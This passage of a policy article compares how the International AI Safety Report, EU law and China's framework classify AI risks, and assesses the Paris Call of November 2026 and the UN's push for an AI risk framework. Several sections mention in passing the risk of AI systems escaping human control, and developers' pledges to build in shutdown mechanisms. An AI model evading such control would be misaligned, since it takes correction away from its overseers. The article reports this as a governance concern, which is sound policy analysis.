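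In its discussion of systemic risks, the report estimates that general-purpose AI could affect around 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 per cent in emerging ones. Studies in the United States and Denmark found no effect on total employment, though other studies found falling employment among young workers in exposed occupations. The chapter on autonomy covers the decline of skills that people stop practising. In one clinical study, doctors became about 6 per cent worse at finding tumours unaided after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis.

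The report and EU law define "systemic" risk differently. In the report, a systemic risk results from the widespread use of capable AI across society and the economy. In EU law, it is a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, however that harm comes about. Making a pathogen with a model's help is therefore classed as malicious use in the report but as a systemic risk under EU law. Mass unemployment is a systemic risk in the report, but it is not one of the four risks that the EU's code requires every signatory to assess.

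The second edition is also narrower than the first, which covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues wanted to concentrate on risks at the frontier and leave broader concerns to other bodies, including a new United Nations panel. Races between developers appear in the chapter on risk management, as a pressure to put speed before safety, but have no category of their own. The lack of a category is a serious omission for diplomats, because a race between states is the threat that most clearly needs an agreement between states.

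The report makes no policy recommendations and sets no thresholds. Its chapter on loss of control explains that thresholds are hard to set partly because researchers cannot yet say what level of ability should make safeguards mandatory. The chapter adds that even with an agreed level, abilities may combine in ways that make it hard to tell when a model has passed it. Disagreement about limits therefore has partly scientific causes, but better science would not remove the incentive to race.

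### China's own list

China's framework also has three categories, but it divides the risks differently. Chinese state technical bodies published version 2.0 in September 2025. It separates risks inherent in the technology, risks from its use, and secondary effects on society. The listed risks include the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and AI escaping human control. They also include "cognitive" risks, such as propaganda and "information cocoons", in which people see only what already suits them.

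The framework proposes grading risks by a system's capability, the setting in which people use it and how widely they use it. China's binding rules are in separate regulations, such as those on generative AI services offered to the public. The overlap with the Western lists on weapons and loss of control gives negotiators a place to start, though China would not necessarily accept the same test, inspector or threshold.

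### Matching institutions to threats

Proposals for international bodies usually combine several functions, which suit different threats:

| Function | Threats it suits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Those whose likelihood experts dispute, such as loss of control and job losses | It cannot stop anyone |
| Common standards | Malfunctions, and misuse of models on sale | Developers outside the system can ignore them |
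| Monitoring and verification | Races between states, and secret development | Inspectors need access to data centres |
| Sharing of benefits | Inequality and concentrated power | It may spread dangerous abilities |

A UN advisory body's 2024 recommendations covered most of these functions. The United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'* lists a scientific panel, a regular dialogue between governments, an exchange for technical standards, and a fund and training network for developing countries, but no inspectorate. The General Assembly established the panel and the dialogue in August 2025, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI*. The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 named misinformation, discrimination, privacy violations, cyberattacks and a superintelligence that people might find hard to control.

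Common standards had support from industry. At the G7 summit of wealthy democracies in June 2026, Altman called for an international forum to set testing standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and help countries cooperate (KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026)). A 2026 G7 text published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications names malicious cyber activity and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and is meant to make risk assessments easier to compare. Standards protect least against a determined attacker, who needs only one capable model without safeguards.

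Stopping a race requires verification, and the draft halt agreement would use inspectors for this. In September 2026, 20 countries, including Germany, South Africa and Turkey, gave the idea limited support. They stated that UN members should explore an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). On the same day, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

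Sharing the benefits of AI addresses a different grievance, unequal use. Bengio and colleagues report that over half of working-age people use AI in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but under a tenth do in many poorer countries. Sharing benefits can also give states a reason to accept limits. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, offers help with civilian nuclear power to states that give up nuclear weapons. This bargain is harder to copy with general-purpose models, because the same model may help with both medicine and weapons. Specialised medical or agricultural tools would be safer to share.

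Governments have so far created bodies to assess and discuss AI risks, and these functions are the easiest to accept. No international body can yet inspect a frontier developer.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and companies together to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the Canadian government's list of signatories:

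- *States*: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- *Companies*: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
- *Civil society*: AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI.

BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan as an endorser, but the Canadian list does not include it. Japan and Britain took part in the meeting, and the American treasury secretary attended.

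ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the commitments. Signatories will build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with special attention to cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. These risks fall into the first two categories of the International AI Safety Report. Developers promise to disclose known risks, give qualified independent evaluators access, and build in ways to shut down their systems. Governments promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, and plan secure channels for whistleblowers.

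The most useful promise may be to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format in one public repository, which would make it easier for outsiders to compare companies' thresholds. However, the French communiqué contains no timetable or penalties (Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026)). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, also stressed that states might choose different ways to monitor models, so states that use the same test may still adopt different rules.

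### The UN's one-year deadline

Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" for AI risk within a year, with independent oversight (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He was speaking at a summit on AI safety in Barbados. HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* lists shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight as the suggested starting points.

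Unlike the Paris Call, Guterres's call has a deadline, but he cannot oblige any state to meet it. His term finishes at the end of 2026, so a successor will have to pursue the plan. Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale* describes the rivalry between the United States and China as the main obstacle. Britain, which will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, plans to put AI near the top of its agenda. This would give negotiators another forum in which the United States and China normally take part.

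### First step or substitute?

Supporters of declarations can cite the ozone treaties as a precedent. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states to do research and share information, without requiring them to cut any chemical. Two years later the Montreal Protocol added binding limits. AI governance has partly followed this pattern at the national level. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, the year after the Seoul commitments, and California now requires large developers to publish such frameworks and follow them. The Seoul commitments were only partly responsible for these frameworks, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already written theirs in 2023.

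Critics can point to the 1992 climate convention, whose members agreed on the danger while global emissions kept rising for decades. They can also point to the Seoul commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI both made them and later loosened their own rules, and nothing agreed at Seoul gave a government the power to stop them. Olson argued in 2025, in *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe*, that governments should already have been turning the voluntary promises into requirements, with clear capability thresholds that trigger audits. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that Canada needed what was in the Paris Call, but that it would never work without regulators to follow up.

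Frontier AI, like ozone-depleting chemicals, has few producers, which makes limits easier to supervise. Unlike CFCs, however, it has no ready substitute, so restraint would be expensive, as it is with climate change. There is therefore some reason to hope for rules on testing and incident reports, which are cheap, but much less for a cap on capability.

The claim that declarations replace binding limits also holds only if governments would otherwise have adopted some. There is little sign that they would have done so internationally, given the American position, so the Paris Call probably displaced no treaty. The criticism is stronger within countries, where a government can present a signed declaration as action and put off a law that it could pass alone. This is close to Martin-Bariteau's complaint about Canada. Declarations are more likely to lead to limits if they produce something a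 regulator can use. The Paris Call's repository could provide this if developers report the same tests in the same way, because governments could then choose a score that triggers an inspection or an emergency meeting. Without Google, Meta and the Chinese developers, though, the repository would omit many of the models that such a rule would have to cover.
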